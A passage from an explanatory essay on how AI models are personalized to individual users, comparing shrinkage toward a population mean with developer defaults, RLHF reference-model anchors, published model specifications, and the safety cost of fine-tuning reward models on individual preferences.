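to the total squared error. This cost shrinks as users' records grow. With T = 1 and a noise variance of 4 per choice, a default one unit away from the mean adds 1 to the average user's squared error before any choices, 0.25 after four choices and 0.04 after fifteen.

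The move improves the estimate for anyone whose true preference is closer to c than to m and worsens it for typical users. Estimates worsen most for users on the far side of m from the default. The table uses the earlier example of nine Anas at +2.2 and one Ben at −2.2, with v = 2 and w fixed at 0.47.

| Target | Error for each Ana | Error for Ben | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 (the population mean) | 0.49 | 4.91 | 0.93 |
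| 0 (no preference about detail) | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| −1 (fairly short answers) | 3.36 | 0.84 | 3.11 |
| 3 (more detail than anyone wants) | 0.62 | 8.16 | 1.37 |

The neutral target nearly doubles the average error, but it cuts Ben's by almost two-thirds. It also leaves all ten users better off than with their own data alone, which would give each an error of 2. The population mean leaves Ben much worse off than his own data would. A default that overshoots the majority's taste, as in the last row, is worse than the mean for everyone.

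A developer who uses a default should also give more weight to users' own data. When the target is not the mean, the formula for the best w uses T + (m − c)², the average squared distance from the target, instead of T. With the neutral target, this raises w to 0.71 and lowers the average error from 1.82 to 1.42.

### Anchors already in use

Developers who train a language model to score well with a reward model usually penalize it for departing from a reference model, which is typically the same language model before this stage of training. Bose and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their solution implies that, for two responses A and B,

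log odds of writing A over B = reference model's log odds + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Suppose the reference model writes the detailed answer 90% of the time, and the reward model has learned Ana's and Ben's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, Ben still gets a detailed answer half the time, because his reward difference of −2.2 only cancels the reference model's log odds of +2.2. Ana gets one 99% of the time. Doubling β raises Ben's share of detailed answers to 75%, and halving it lowers the share to 10%.

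Unlike shrinkage, this pull doesn't weaken as Ben makes more choices, since β is normally the same for a new user and for one with a thousand choices. A developer could lower β for users with long records, but a weaker penalty risks more damage when a language model finds responses that the reward model scores too highly.

LoRe can have a second anchor, the pretrained reward model it builds on. Its published objective does not penalize departures from a default, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code includes an optional penalty that pulls the basis functions toward the pretrained model. A stronger penalty makes the basis functions more alike, which also makes different users' scores more alike.

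The code also mistakenly anchored to a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of the weights that the pretrained model uses to produce its score, so the penalty pulled toward an arbitrary direction that represented nobody's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, then ran LoRe with the penalty switched off, which they consider the most favorable setting for LoRe.

### Whose preferences a default contains

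A developer default may itself contain an average of earlier people's preferences. A pretrained reward model has usually learned from comparisons pooled across earlier raters, so it tends to rank responses as most of those raters would. A reference model has learned from example answers that somebody wrote or selected, and it may already have been through a round of RLHF. Choosing between a default and the population mean can therefore be partly a choice between the preferences of past raters and those of current users.

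The developer default and the population mean can differ noticeably. On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single direction to the dataset's own raters, and it was about 4 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. On Community Alignment, the gain was 3 to 7 points, depending on the fit. The pretrained and fitted scores were still fairly similar, correlating at 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment.

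A population mean may suit only the population it came from. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted choices in Community Alignment less accurately than the pretrained model did. A developer serving a new kind of user might therefore do better with a general default until those users provide some data.

Companies also adjust their defaults to match what users seem to want. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened the default thinking time of one ChatGPT model in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It released an update in March based on user feedback about tone and relevance, and another in May that made overly long or bullet-heavy answers less frequent. These adjustments move a default toward a population mean, although the company decides whose feedback counts and how much.

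### What developers' documents let users change

OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on August 18, 2026, is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since September 2025, it has sorted rules and instructions into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer of an application has specified a preference. A user with no history and no settings therefore gets the defaults. The last column of the table translates OpenAI's categories into the shrinkage formula.

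| Type of rule | Examples | What can change it | Data weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Limits on help with catastrophic or physical harm | Nothing a user or application developer does | Always 0 |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | Only an explicit instruction | 0 for anything inferred from behavior |
| Guideline | Tone, style | An instruction or an indirect cue | Can rise with the user's record |

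The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists user history among the cues that can override a guideline. In the October version, OpenAI also commits to never letting personalization override anything above the guideline level in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Under these rules, a personalized reward model could learn that a user likes short answers, but not that they like flattering falsehoods. OpenAI explains that requiring an explicit instruction for a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

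Users can also change some defaults directly. As of January 2026, ChatGPT's personalization menu let them choose a base style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji use. Such a setting replaces the default for that user immediately, whereas a model might need fifteen or more choices from the user to learn the same preference.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly separates a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can lift from defaults that operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users can adjust within limits.

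These documents state what the companies intend, which may differ from what users get. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. The Model Spec also covers the model rather than product features such as memory, and it deliberately omits training details. Users therefore can't learn from it how much weight ChatGPT gives to their own history compared with other people's preferences.

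### What a default can protect

A fixed anchor can keep a model safe while it learns a user's preferences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. It then tested the model on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, which the paper calls a "personalization tax".

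The large drops occurred with simulated users from PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS. Scores stayed about the same with real raters of Reddit summaries, but a majority vote among the five raters already predicted 81–87% of each rater's choices, so there was little to personalize.

The P-SOUPS users differ only in the expertise, amount of information and style they prefer, and none of them asked for less safety. The reward model probably got worse at judging safety as a side effect of training on choices that had little to do with safety. Further training on everyone's pooled choices might have had some of the same effect, and the paper's test doesn't separate the effect of personalization from that of further training in general.

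Shrinkage would handle this case differently, because choices about style contain almost no information about a user's views on safety. For safety, v is extremely large and w is close to 0, so the estimate should stay at the target, whatever the target is. The result is a reason to anchor safety to something, but it doesn't show that a developer's default is a better anchor than the population mean. A separate argument for the default is that a dangerous answer can hurt people other than the user, so neither one user's preferences nor the average user's should settle whether the model gives it.

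A default can also be public. OpenAI argues that a written target helps people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake, and gives them something definite to criticize. A population mean is much harder to examine because it is spread across a model's parameters and can change whenever developers retrain the model on new users. But a written default still leaves many details unspecified. For example, an instruction to be direct doesn't determine whether an answer about mortgages should have three sentences or ten.

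Defaults are less stable than this argument suggests, at least for style. Between January 22 and May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced five updates to the style or tone of ChatGPT's models. The January update made the default personality more conversational, and a February update to the same model made its tone more measured. A user who liked the January version could read about the February change, but still had to adjust to it or change the settings.

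### The developer's judgment in place of the users'

The main objection to a developer default is that a company decides what users with no preference data should get. OpenAI reports that any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens have written parts of it, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It also collects public feedback, which has led to many changes. But users don't vote on the result, and a company may have commercial reasons to prefer some defaults over others.

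In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) object that a small number of developers and researchers usually set norms for hundreds of millions of users, which can leave some groups out. They see personalization as a possible remedy, but warn that without limits it could lead to large-scale profiling, reinforce people's biases and exploit vulnerable users. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. A developer that fixes the safety defaults and personalizes the rest decides both for its users.

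Defaults also tend to last longer than the shrinkage formula implies. Cass Sunstein's *Deciding by Default* (2013) gives three reasons people keep them. Changing a default takes effort, people may take the default as a recommendation, and they may see any departure from it as a loss. The formula assumes that a user's own data gradually replace the target, but when a setting changes only through a menu, w stays at 0 for everyone who never opens that menu, even after years of use.

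A default could also change what people like. In the toy model of converging tastes, shrinking toward a fixed default instead of the population mean would also move the average taste toward that default. If w stays at 0.5, the gap between them shrinks by 5% each round, leaving 36% of it after twenty rounds. The developer would then find that the default suits users well, partly because it has changed their tastes.

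Sunstein compares setting one default for everyone, asking people to choose, and personalizing defaults based on what is known about them. Which is best depends on how much effort choosing takes and how much harm mistakes cause. A single default works well when a question is technical or people want similar things. Asking works better when people differ and know what they want. Personalized defaults avoid much of the effort of choosing, but they require personal data and trust in whoever sets them.

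For chatbots, the best option therefore depends partly on T, how much users vary. If users differ widely in how much detail they want, one question about length could prevent large errors. The data from real raters may suggest that they barely differ, in which case asking would reduce errors only slightly and a default close to the mean would suit almost everyone.

### A different target for each question

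A developer can choose a different target for each trait, because the loss formula applies to each one separately. The same system can shrink toward a developer default for safety and toward the population mean for style. The weight on the user's data would then stay at 0 for safety, however long the user's record, but rise for style with each informative choice.

The population mean is a reasonable target for length, tone and formatting if the aim is the lowest total error. A different target may be better for limiting the largest error for any one user. In the example of nine Anas and one Ben, the neutral target of 0 does this because it is equally far from both types. A developer could also pick a target between 0 and the population mean, such as 1, which gives Ben an error of 3.4 and each Ana an error of 0.8.

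Safety and style are hard to separate. Suppose Ben usually picks the shorter of two medical answers, and the longer ones usually contain a warning about side effects. A model could conclude that he dislikes warnings when he only dislikes length. One solution is to apply his personal scores only to responses that meet a fixed safety standard. The model could then give him the shortest answer that includes the warning.

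Someone must also decide which questions count as safety and which as style. In the Pell Grant example, a system that treats mentioning the grant as a matter of style would mention it to new users less often. Always mentioning it by default would give most users one sentence they don't want, but could help a few pay for college. The cost formula would count that default as an error, because it doesn't include how much each user stands to gain or lose.
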